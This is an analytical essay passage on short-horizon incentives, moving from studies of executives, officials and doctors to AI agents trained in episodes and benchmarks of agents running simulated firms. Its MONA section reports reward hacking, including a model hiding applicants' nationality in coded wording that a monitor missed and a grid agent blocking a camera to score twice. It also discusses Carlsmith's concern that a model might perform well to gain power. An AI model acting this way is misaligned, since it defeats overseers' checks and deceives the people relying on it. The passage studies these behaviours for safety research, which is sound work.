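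This is still much better evidence about incentives than the retirement studies provide. A rule-maker with no interest in any one firm's research budget changed the timing of pay at hundreds of firms. Executives of every age responded within a year, and researchers didn't have to guess when they planned to retire. Ladika and Sautner also cite a consistent result from Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), who measured how much of a chief executive's equity was due to vest in each quarter. Boards had fixed those dates when they granted the equity years before, so current investment opportunities are unlikely to explain them. Investment grew more slowly when more equity was about to vest. A typical difference in vesting (one standard deviation) went with a slowdown of about 11% of the average firm's investment rate.

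Most senior managers surveyed by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) said they would cut or delay investment to meet a short-term target. The obvious remedy is to make executives' pay vest later, perhaps after they have left.

### New chief executives cut as well

Investment usually doesn't recover when a new chief executive arrives with years ahead, which suggests that short horizons are not the only cause of underinvestment. It did recover at Eli Lilly, but in Murphy and Zimmerman's sample it was the new executives who cut R&D, in each of their first four years. Firms that have just changed leader put less into research and pension funds, even after adjustment for industry trends, and their short-term profits rise. A new chief executive may want quick results to secure the job, which is the motive in Narayanan's model of managers who are not about to leave.

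The habit isn't universal. Du and Lin studied changes of chief executive from 1992 to 2004 and found higher spending on research and advertising where the new chief executive received more pay in options, had spent less time at the firm or had replaced someone the board forced out.

Pan, Wang and Weisbach studied whole tenures in a much larger sample, 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 US firms between 1980 and 2009. They counted capital spending and acquisitions of other businesses as investment, but not R&D. Yearly investment, as a share of the firm's existing plant and equipment, was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in an executive's first three years than later. The median rate was 24%, so new executives invested roughly a quarter to a third less than normal. The chance that a firm would sell or close part of its business in a given year peaked at 21.2% the year after the change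 of executive and fell to 13.7% by year eight.

Poor performance doesn't explain this cycle. Pan and colleagues also found it in 497 cases where the previous chief executive had died, fallen ill or reached retirement age, and so probably hadn't left because of the firm's results.

Much of the early cutting looks sensible. New executives shut down an unusual number of the units that their predecessors had set up and that ranked in the bottom tenth for profitability. The predecessors had been unwilling to admit these mistakes, while the new executives had no attachment to the units. The investments executives made later in their tenures look less sensible. As they appointed more of their own board members, they bought more companies, and investors reacted worse to the news of each purchase. Late in a tenure, the reaction was negative on average.

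Total spending is a poor guide to how well an administrator is looking after a long-lived system. A departing executive can spend heavily on acquisitions that the next one will have to sell, and anyone judging by spending alone would wrongly rate the departing executive as the better administrator.

The cycle also weakens the case against Dechow and Sloan. Cazier's method compares an executive's last years with the same person's earlier ones. But if new executives keep research spending low at first, as Murphy and Zimmerman's figures suggest, their last years may look normal only because their first years were unusually low. The method controls for differences between companies, such as the biotechnology company and the cement maker, but it also picks up anything that changes as an executive settles into the job.

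*Impact of Internal Governance on a CEO's Investment Cycle*, a follow-up to the work on cycles, covers 3,529 changes of chief executive between 1996 and 2017. It does find that investment fell before chief executives left, at least among those aged 56 or over. The fall was smaller where they shared decisions with their senior colleagues, who have a reason to object to cuts because one of them may run the firm next. The measure of sharing is rather crude, however. It counts job titles, and treats it as a sign of poor balance if the chief executive holds an unusually large or small proportion of the top team's titles.

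### Governors and mayors who cannot run again

Term limits let researchers compare elected officials who can stand again with those who can't, a comparison that isn't available for firms. Everyone knows in advance which officials are barred from standing again, and an official's results don't affect when the limit applies.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared US governors who could run again with governors who couldn't, from 1950 to 1986. Their reasoning is close to the argument about reputation in firms. A governor who hopes for another term works to convince voters of his or her ability, and that incentive disappears in the last permitted term. They found that taxes and spending rose when a term limit applied, but only under Democrats. They also report that the resulting cycle lowered state income in the years when the limit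 applied.

Higher taxes and spending do not necessarily show neglect of the future, since the money might have gone into bridges. The fall in state income suggests that something went wrong, but short horizons alone would not explain why only one party reacts. The difference in taxes and spending also faded over the following decades, which puzzled researchers for some time.

The likely explanation is that two effects offset each other. Under a two-term limit, a governor who can't run again has usually won twice. Voters have had a chance to remove weak governors, and those who remain have four years of experience. Growth is higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs are lower, under governors who can still run than under equally experienced governors who can't. But these outcomes are also better under re-elected governors than under first-term ones when both can run again. The two effects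 are about the same size, so comparing first and last terms can show no difference even though losing the prospect of re-election makes governors perform worse.

The same caution applies to the more striking evidence from Brazil, where mayors can serve two terms in a row. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audit reports to measure how much public money mayors had misappropriated. First-term mayors, who could still run again, misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their second and final term. The gap was wider where people had less access to information, perhaps because the wish to be re-elected matters most when there is little else to restrain a mayor.

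Second-term mayors are a selected group too. If voters vote out the most corrupt mayors, those who remain should be more honest than average, and the true effect of being unable to run again would be larger than 27%. If mayors get better at stealing with practice, the true effect would be smaller. In an early draft of the paper, Ferraz and Finan reported that final-term mayors were more corrupt than first-term mayors but also provided more public goods. The mayors may have become better at running a town.

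Theft also differs from the horizon problem because the mayor gains directly and the town loses the money at once. A mayor who skips repairs to a water main gains a little time or money, and the damage appears years later under a successor. The Brazilian result shows that officials behave worse when they have less to lose, but it is only indirect evidence about investment that pays off after they leave.

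### Budgets and shifts that run out

Officials who stay in office can still face a deadline when their budgets expire. US federal agencies generally lose any money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies' spending on contracts in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Technology projects that began in that week later received substantially lower quality ratings. One agency that was allowed to carry unspent technology money into the next year had only a small year-end rush.

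A budget deadline was enough to make these officials choose badly, even though their jobs were not ending. Most were back at work the following week, and some would have to live with the projects they had just bought. The deadline made them spend too much rather than too little. The remedy was also unusually simple, since the agency that could carry unspent money into the next year needed no new pay scheme or closer supervision.

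Chan (2018), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency doctors accepted fewer new patients as the end of a shift approached. They also spent less time on the patients they accepted late, and their treatment cost more. Ordering a test or admitting a patient can replace an hour of observation, at the hospital's expense. Chan estimated that, in the hour after their usual finishing time, doctors were willing to use more than six dollars of hospital resources to gain free time worth one dollar to them.

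Chan calculated that doctors cut back on new patients late in a shift by roughly as much as a hospital should want, even though doing so looks like shirking. Patients who arrive late get rushed and expensive care if the departing doctor takes them, so it is often better to leave them for the doctor who has just come on. This requires the next doctor to be there already, and the balance between accepting fewer patients and rushing their care varied with how much the doctors' shifts overlapped.

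The doctors in Chan's study are the closest human parallel to an agent near the end of its session. They have the same skills at the end of the shift as at the start, they have no election to win, a colleague is ready to take over, and they want to go home.

### Which of these motives an AI agent could share

The firmest finding is only that executives invest less when they can cash in sooner, and the best evidence for it comes from the 2005 accounting rule. There is also good evidence that the last days of a budget or the last hours of a shift distort decisions. After more than thirty years, researchers still disagree about whether chief executives cut research because they are about to retire, and about whether shareholders lose when they do.

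Most of these people were responding to something that an AI agent doesn't obviously want.

| What was about to end | What changed | Likely motive | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wait before options vest (Ladika and Sautner) | Investment fell by $14 million at the median firm | Selling shares at a high price | A grade that counts early results only |
| The chance of re-election (Ferraz and Finan) | Final-term mayors misappropriated more | Keeping office, and personal gain | An operator who may switch to another model |
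| The budget year (Liebman and Mahoney) | Last-week spending reached 4.9 times the average | Fear of losing unspent money | An allowance of computing time that expires |
| The shift (Chan) | Fewer new patients and costlier care | Going home | A context window that is nearly full |

The last column lists similar situations, but agents in them may not have similar motives. An agent with an expiring allowance of computing time may not want to use it up, and it has no shares to sell or home to go to. In that respect, the human evidence probably overstates the danger.

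In another respect, this evidence may understate the problem with short-horizon AI agents. The executives Dechow and Sloan studied cut research spending less when they owned stock, some oil executives wanted to leave a legacy, and boards could reward executives for research the boards wanted to protect. Each of these gives a departing person some stake in what happens afterward. An agent scored only on tonight's tests has none of these incentives unless its training happened to supply a substitute.

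Incentives also act at different times on executives and AI agents. The chief executives in 2005 knew what their options were worth and changed their plans that year, and an executive whose firm lengthens the vesting period can respond right away. An AI agent working on a ticket usually receives no reward, because its rewards came earlier, in training, and it keeps the habits they produced. An operator who tells a trained agent that its work will be judged in ten years changes the agent's instructions but not the rewards that shaped it.

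## What training in episodes teaches an agent to value

After each episode of reinforcement learning, the training program compares the total reward with what similar attempts usually earn. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in better-than-usual episodes more likely. Suppose an agent attempts the duplicate-invoice ticket eight times and passes the tests each time, four times by adding a check and four by repairing the order records. If the reward depends only on passing, all eight attempts earn the same, and training favours neither method. If the reward also falls a little with every hour of work, the four attempts that added a check score above average because they were quicker, and the agent gradually learns to add checks.

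As in Carlsmith's gold-coin example, the reward doesn't settle what the agent cares about. One agent may add the check because it doesn't care what happens next year. Another may care a great deal about the billing program but add the check because it has learned that graders want tickets closed quickly.

### What happens at the cut-off

Designers limit the length of an episode for two reasons. Sometimes the task itself ends, like a timed race. Often the task would continue, and the designer stops the run only so that the agent can start again somewhere else and meet a wider range of situations. The billing program's task is of the second kind. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) worked out how an agent should learn in each case and what goes wrong when a designer confuses the two.

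Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, *v*(*s*), of the reward still to come from a situation *s*. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the situation it has just left towards a target, *y*. The target is the reward just received, *r*, plus the discounted estimate for the new situation, *s*′. Researchers call this use of one estimate to improve another "bootstrapping". For a task that really ends at step *T*, the target after step *t* is

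$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode has ended for any reason}\\ r+\gamma\,v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent's estimate of a situation's value depends on how many steps are left in the episode, so the agent has to know that number. The same situation may be worth a lot with fifty steps left and nothing with one.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a trap. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump for a reward of 1 into a place it can never leave, where every further step gives a reward of −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping at the first step earns −8, jumping at the ninth earns 0, and jumping at the tenth earns 1. An agent that knows how many steps remain learns to jump at the last one, while an agent that doesn't know does best by never jumping.

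The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward by hopping forward. When it could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end and fall over, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot had no interests outside the task, but it still learned to sacrifice its ability to keep hopping when nothing afterwards counted towards its reward.

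For a task that continues after the run stops, the target changes to

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r+\gamma\,v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out.}\end{cases}$$

In partial-episode bootstrapping, when a time limit ends a run, the algorithm adds its estimate of the reward that would have followed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step forever has a value of −100. Jumping into it for an immediate reward of 1 is therefore worth 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent has no reason to jump at any point. Pardo and colleagues used this method to train a hopping robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

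Hiding the clock from an agent is a poor substitute for bootstrapping at the cut-off, because it can prevent a last-minute leap and still leave the agent short-sighted throughout the episode. Pardo and colleagues ran three-step episodes in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. An agent that couldn't see the clock, and whose training treated running out of time as a real ending, always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, it learned to head for the goal worth 50.

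In the administrator's equation, the first rule sets the terminal weight *w* to 0 and the second raises it almost to 1. The second rule therefore depends heavily on the estimate of terminal value. The algorithm can estimate what follows when a robot is in mid-hop at step 200, because it has often seen what follows a similar state at step 100. But no training run contains the tenth year of a billing program. Pardo and colleagues say their method needs reliable predictions. Without them, an agent would learn to leave behind whatever the estimate overvalues.

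### Learners that invest beyond their own episode

Carlsmith distinguishes the episode a designer has in mind from the span over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. This distinction raises the opposite possibility, that an agent might look further ahead than its designer intended. In his example, an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. Over a year, generous agents would collect far more points than selfish ones, so one might naturally assume that training would favour generosity.

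Carlsmith thinks, though he calls his understanding hazy, that some common algorithms adjust today's choices using only today's reward. The 10 points still arrive tomorrow, but the algorithm credits them to whatever the agent happens to do tomorrow.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so each learner was supposed to be myopic and defect.

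With a plain policy-gradient algorithm, which resembles the procedure at the start of this section, the learners defected as expected. Some learners cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier moves, so it tends to score well in the comparison and avoid being overwritten. Cooperation was more common when the population was larger and the comparisons more frequent.

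Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes cooperated without any such contest. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and mostly repeats the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for cooperating therefore comes mostly from times when it had just cooperated, when the reward is 0, and its estimate for defecting comes mostly from times when it had just defected, when the reward is −0.5. In three of five runs, this kept the learner cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

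Krueger and colleagues regarded this as a failure. They worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can raise their scores by making readers' tastes easier to predict. Their remedy, "context swapping", moves learners around many copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment benefits whichever learner arrives next. It reduced cooperation almost to the level of the plain algorithm in most versions of the game, but it didn't work in a simulated news recommender.

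A company wants the agent that maintains its billing program to improve the code in ways that help with later work, which context swapping discourages. But a coding agent that trains on a fresh copy of a different codebase for every ticket is in the same situation as the swapped learners, because it never returns to code it has improved.

The learner in this game was a single adjustable number, so the experiment shows that a supposedly myopic method can reward investment across episodes, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens in language models. Carlsmith also cautions that selection between whole models may exert much weaker pressure than the step-by-step adjustments inside training. Still, developers do choose between models, and if they chose partly by the state of customers' code a year later, they would favour models that had left it in good order, even if every training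 episode had lasted an hour.

### Short conversations and distant harm

Some training in short episodes is already meant to teach a model concern for outcomes far beyond the episode. When a developer trains a chatbot to be harmless, each episode may be one conversation. But as Carlsmith points out, the developer wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. No one would accept a model that finished today's task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century from now.

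They can do so because a grader can judge tonight that a bomb is dangerous, without waiting for it to explode.

A refusal is weak evidence of concern, though. A model might refuse out of concern for deaths ten years from now, or because it has learned that requests about bombs get refusals. Both models would pass the same tests and differ only in cases that training never covered. Refusing also takes less work than looking after a long-lived system. A model could be very reluctant to poison anyone's water and still see nothing wrong with leaving the order records in a mess, since they were already that way when it arrived.

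### MONA and the overseer's foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present a method that relies entirely on today's judgment. They start from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, where an innocent-looking early action prepares for a later one that collects the reward. A human overseer may not recognise the plan, but an agent that learns from final results can learn it anyway.

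MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes the quantity that training pushes the agent to increase when it acts at step *i*:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{ordinary training:}\quad & r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T\\ \text{myopic training:}\quad & r_i\\ \text{MONA:}\quad & r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}\end{aligned}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary training lets the agent learn by trial and error which early actions lead to higher rewards later. Under MONA, later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions, so any foresight that training reinforces comes from the overseer.

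If the agent with the ticket proposes to repair the order records, and an experienced programmer judges that this will make refunds much easier to add, the agent earns approval immediately rather than in year two. But if the programmer doesn't see the point of the repair, the agent earns nothing for proposing it, even if the repair is a good idea.

#### The three test environments

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they were thorough. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA,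 the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement during training, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly changed what the model learned, which may have affected these results.

In the second environment, the model handled loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

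Ordinary training produced a model that passed an applicant's nationality to itself through coded wording. It described a Welsh applicant's finances in neutral terms, but used more doubtful terms for identical finances when the applicant was English. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change, and was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

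In the third environment, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. If the agent first pushed a box in front of the camera, it could then put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. When training optimized for reward far enough ahead, the agent learned this trick. When training optimized only one step ahead, with good guidance from the overseer, the agent pushed in one box and stopped.

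Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary the length of the training horizon and the accuracy of the overseer. When they added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, they found an intermediate horizon at which the agent did the job properly without blocking the camera.

In the programming environment, ordinary training taught the model to use one step to make the next one easier. The model did this dishonestly, but a good maintainer also does work now to make later work easier. MONA removes the reward for both kinds of preparation, so the overseer has to reward the useful kind by approving of it.

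#### What MONA gives up

The cheating returned in the loan office when Farquhar and colleagues tried a way of checking approvals against results, as an overseer would naturally want to do. A frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the success of its decision determined the approval for the rewritten text. This failed because the doubtful tone influenced the frozen copy too. The researchers conclude that approval must depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

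This is a serious restriction for anyone responsible for a long-lived system. An overseer can judge a repair from general experience of how repairs turn out, but the best evidence about a particular repair is what happened to the system afterwards, and under MONA that can't affect the agent's reward.

MONA also lowers performance. Almost by definition, it earns less measured reward than ordinary training. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that baffled experts at the time and that they later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn such a move under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. The loss is worth accepting when the measured reward is unreliable and the agent's plans are hard to check. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised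 against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers. It also leaves the agent with a reason to make its actions look more useful than they are, because the overseer's opinion is part of the reward. Stein's managers had a similar reason to inflate their earnings.

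### Measuring patience

If training doesn't determine how much weight a model gives to later outcomes, researchers can try to measure it. They usually use a method from experiments on people, offering the model a choice between money now and more money later.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices, where a lower rate indicates more patience.

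The rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. The table applies some of them to repairing the order records, which takes 100 hours and saves 30 hours a year for eight years.

| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Value today of the hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 194 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 190 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 149 |

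Even the least patient model should therefore choose the repair, provided it treats hours as it treats dollars and counts everything the company saves. If one of these models skips the repair, the kind of impatience Fish and colleagues measured is probably not the reason.

The measurements were fairly consistent. Fish and colleagues found that only Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices fitted a single interest rate poorly, and that newer models tended to fit better. Models that were told which rate to use nearly always applied it correctly. The researchers also tested whether a trivial change in wording would matter by giving the user 36 different names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the results.

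Other studies have found less consistent results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end of the range. Several models' answers implied that a delay makes money more valuable, which makes no economic sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of up to about $85 and found that most of them, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond to delays and rewards in any regular way.

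The models were also more patient than people in the most detailed comparison. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire in which a sum *x* due in *d* days is valued at *x*/(1 + *kd*), where *k* is the discount rate. People have a *k* of about 0.013, so $100 in a month is worth about $72 to them now. The models' rates were below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87. But their patience was unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

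The spread of results suggests that a model's patience changes with the situation. Fish and colleagues show that a large model can answer one kind of question consistently, but they asked only about a user's money. A model that gives sensible advice about savings may be repeating financial advice from its training text, and it could still neglect the upkeep of a codebase.

In a second experiment, more relevant to an agent with a deadline, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In the main test, the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, so the larger sum would arrive too late to count. Only leading models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to follow a rule of thumb that failed at longer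 deadlines. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on which option came first.

The leading models gave the right answer, since money that arrives after the deadline can't help meet it. But the result also means that a capable model adjusts its patience to the deadline it is given. If a ticket implies that only tonight's tests matter, the same ability could lead an agent to reject the repair, even though it would recommend the repair if asked about the next ten years. A weaker model might ignore the deadline, but that wouldn't show that it was a good steward.

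It may also be possible to adjust a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the parts of Qwen3-4B most involved in these choices and altered their activity while the model was running. This raised the odds that the model preferred a long-term answer to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger changes made its writing worse, and the researchers call the evidence for this kind of control suggestive.

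### What a deployed agent might do

A deployed agent might ignore whatever happens after its task, as Krueger's plain learner and the robot that fell over at the finish did. However, both of those started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about maintenance, debt and regret. When a question mentions a later benefit, the model usually gives it some weight. But the tickets that agents work on seldom mention effects ten years later, so an agent could consider the future when asked about it and still overlook it in its ordinary work. Experiments in which agents run simulated firms come closer to testing this, because the agent has to consider the future without being prompted.

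An agent might instead treat the future as human stewards do, because it learned from their writing. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that gave an impatient answer about small sums of money. When asked why, the model replied that it had used "a model of common human decision-making", estimating a typical human discount rate and working out where a person would switch from one option to the other.

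That is only one model's account of itself, and models can give plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. If imitation fully explained their behavior, models should also be about as impatient as people, but most of the recent measurements found them more patient. They may be imitating people's written advice, which is more patient than people's behavior. In that case an agent might maintain a codebase as a good textbook recommends. But people have also written about officials rushing to spend their budgets in the last week of the year, and an agent could pick up that habit without the officials' reasons for it.

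Finally, an agent might pursue goals of its own that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. Training might happen to produce a long-term goal early on, because that goal also leads to good work in the short term. Or, once a model understands that it is in training, giving it a long-term goal might be the easiest way for training to improve its score, since a model that wants influence later has a reason to perform well now. The most worrying version is a model that performs well largely to gain power for itself or other AIs. In 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. This is a personal estimate based on arguments, and the experiments with simple learners do little to confirm or refute it.

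A long-term goal could make an agent better at administering a billing program or more dangerous, depending on the goal. An agent that wanted the program to run well in ten years would repair the order records without being asked. An agent that wanted power might also repair them, because good work would persuade the company to put it in charge of more systems.

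## How AI agents run simulated firms and shared resources up to a final day

An agent running a simulated firm decides each week how much to spend on the future, and researchers can watch what it does as the last day approaches. Suppose such an agent looks after the billing program for 500 days and stops all repairs on day 450. It may have worked out that repairs can no longer raise its score, which would be correct play. It may be bad at planning repairs, in which case it probably neglected them on day 100 too. Or it may tend to neglect upkeep whenever an end is in sight, even when its score rewards upkeep. A better scoring rule would fix the neglect in the first case, but probably not in the other two.

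### Twenty years in charge of a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts 15 language models in charge of simulated football clubs for 20 in-game years. The agent trades players, negotiates contracts, builds facilities, develops young players from an academy and picks the team, and a board can fire it. The game stops for decisions between 340 and 400 times. Each stop starts a new conversation, so the agent has to keep its plans in a notebook. In the main version, the other 15 clubs follow fixed scripts, and each model plays in three worlds.

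A formula produces the score, with no human or AI judge. For a club that has gained value over the 20 years, it is

$$S=18\ln\left(1+\frac{H}{60}\right)+10\ln\left(1+\frac{V}{40}\right)+6\ln\left(1+\frac{M}{80}\right).$$

*H* stands for honours, with 100 points for each league title and 20 for a top-four finish. *V* is the club's average net worth over the last three seasons, adjusted for inflation of 4% a year, minus its net worth on the first day. *V* is zero if the agent hands back a club as valuable as the one it took over. *M* is the average value of the squad over the same three seasons, included so that an agent can't win by selling its players and hoarding the cash. Because of the logarithms, each further success adds less to the score. The first title adds 17.7 points, the second 8.7 and the fourteenth about 1.3.

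This score includes a terminal value, but only as the club's accounts measure it. The accounts count players at 80% of market value, buildings under construction at half, and cash beyond three times the annual wage bill at 30%.

All 15 models completed every run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with an average of 90.9, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 36.9. A careful hand-written script averaged 17.1, while another script that could read the game's hidden information averaged 95.5. Six people played the game for the first time, and the board permanently fired four of them before the end. The best of the six scored 74.6.

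A shorter test would have had a different winner. In one of the three worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished twelfth. Fable 5 was fifth after five years. The models' order after five years had almost no relation to their final order. The rank correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.19. By year 15, it had risen to 0.78.

An agent can also sacrifice the future early in its tenure. Wang and colleagues ran a separate league in which all 15 models managed rival clubs in the same world. After five years, Gemini 3 Flash was top of the table, but its club's net worth was 6 million credits below zero. By year ten it was 77 million below. The board later fired Gemini 3 Flash twice, and the model finished thirteenth in the overall scores.

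### Less building near the end

To see whether models prepared for the end, Wang and colleagues counted two kinds of action whose benefits come slowly, investing in facilities and promoting young players from the academy. They compared each model's yearly rate in years 2 to 16 with its rate in years 17 to 20. Fable 5 fell from 2.4 such actions a season to 0.8, and GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's models, fell from 1.4 to 0.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19.

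Models that cut back more tended to score higher. The rank correlation between the change and the final score was −0.58, the strongest for any behaviour that Wang and colleagues examined. They call cutting back "endgame awareness", because a training centre that opens after the last match can't affect results.

With only 15 models, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in forty. Within the individual worlds the correlations were −0.31, −0.34 and −0.28, and chance would produce any one of those fairly often. Wang and colleagues also tried several other behaviours and dropped some because the direction of the link changed from world to world. That makes it more likely that at least one surviving link is due to chance. They describe all these links as correlational, and causal tests have yet to be done.

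A model could also build less in year 18 because it had already built what it needed. The script with access to hidden information paid for its academy and training facilities early so that their benefits would accumulate. A model that did the same would show a late fall whether or not the approaching end affected its decisions. This would also explain the link between a late fall and high scores, because building early raises the score. However, total investment in facilities was unrelated to the score, so building more was not enough.

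There are exceptions as well. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, raised its slow-payoff activity at the end and still came fifth.

Late building isn't always a mistake under this score. Suppose a training centre costs 10 million credits, would eventually bring the club 20 million, and is still under construction when the run ends. If the accounts start from its cost, they value it at 5 million. The score then counts 20 million of later benefits as 5 million, which is a terminal weight *w* of 0.25 in the administrator's equation. Building is justified only if *w* is at least 0.5, so the agent should refuse.

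But if the club has far more cash than three years' wages, its last 10 million counts as only 3 million. Spending that money on the training centre replaces 3 million of discounted cash with 5 million of unfinished building, which raises the score. A rich club therefore has a reason to build in year 19, and many of these clubs were rich. At the end of a typical season, the median model held cash equal to 90% of its club's net worth. Claude Opus 4.8 held 134%, which is possible because net worth discounts the excess cash. So Gemini 3.5 Flash may not have been as foolish as it looks, although nothing suggests that it had done this calculation.

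The agents cut back on buildings without stripping their clubs of value. In the world where DeepSeek led early, all 15 clubs had a higher net worth in year 20 than in year 15, and 12 had a more valuable squad, before adjusting for inflation. Fable 5's squad value rose from 443 million to 634 million during the years when it cut back hardest on slow-payoff actions. A new manager would have inherited a strong team. It is harder to tell whether they would also have found worn-out facilities and an empty academy, because the score does not measure the following ten years.

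Contract renewals are a better test of ordinary upkeep, because they come up throughout the game and the expiry dates are known in advance. Fable 5 typically opened talks 18 months before a contract expired, while Opus 4.8 typically opened them 10 months before and left a fifth of them to the last six months. Earlier renewal correlated with higher scores in all three worlds (0.45 overall). The final day can't explain the late renewals, because the models renewed late throughout their tenure.

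### A startup graded on its final cash

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, used a much narrower score. Their agents ran NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The score was the company's cash at the end, and the company went bankrupt if its cash fell below zero. Customers, reputation and product quality could bring in cash before the last day but did not themselves count toward the final score, so *w* was 0 for everything except cash.

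In the simulator, a company can live off past investment for a while. Customers pay every 30 days, and when a bill comes due they cancel if no plan offers enough quality for its price. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. A company that stops developing its product therefore saves the development money immediately and continues to collect payments while its customers leave gradually over the following months.

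An agent scored on cash should at some point stop investing. For example, if it costs $60 to win a customer who brings in a profit of $20 every 30 days, the company needs 90 days to recover the cost, so advertising stops being worthwhile roughly 90 days before the end, around day 410. Research projects stop being worthwhile earlier, because they take days or weeks to finish and then need time to attract customers.

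Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. Only three finished their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. These three also played the football game, so we can compare what they left behind under the two scores.

| Model | Squad value in the football game, year 15 to year 20 (millions of credits) | Final cash in the startup, best run | Customers in that run |
|---|---|---|---|
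| Claude Fable 5 | 443 to 634 | $12.6 million | A small base into the final week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 217 to 274 | $11.3 million | None left by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 160 to 216 | $2.4 million | Fell to zero mid-run |

In the game whose score included the squad, all three agents left a more valuable squad than they had five years earlier. Two of the three ended the other game, which scored only cash, with an empty company and still made money. One would expect this from agents that follow their scores, but the games differ in many other ways, and each row of the table describes only one run of each game.

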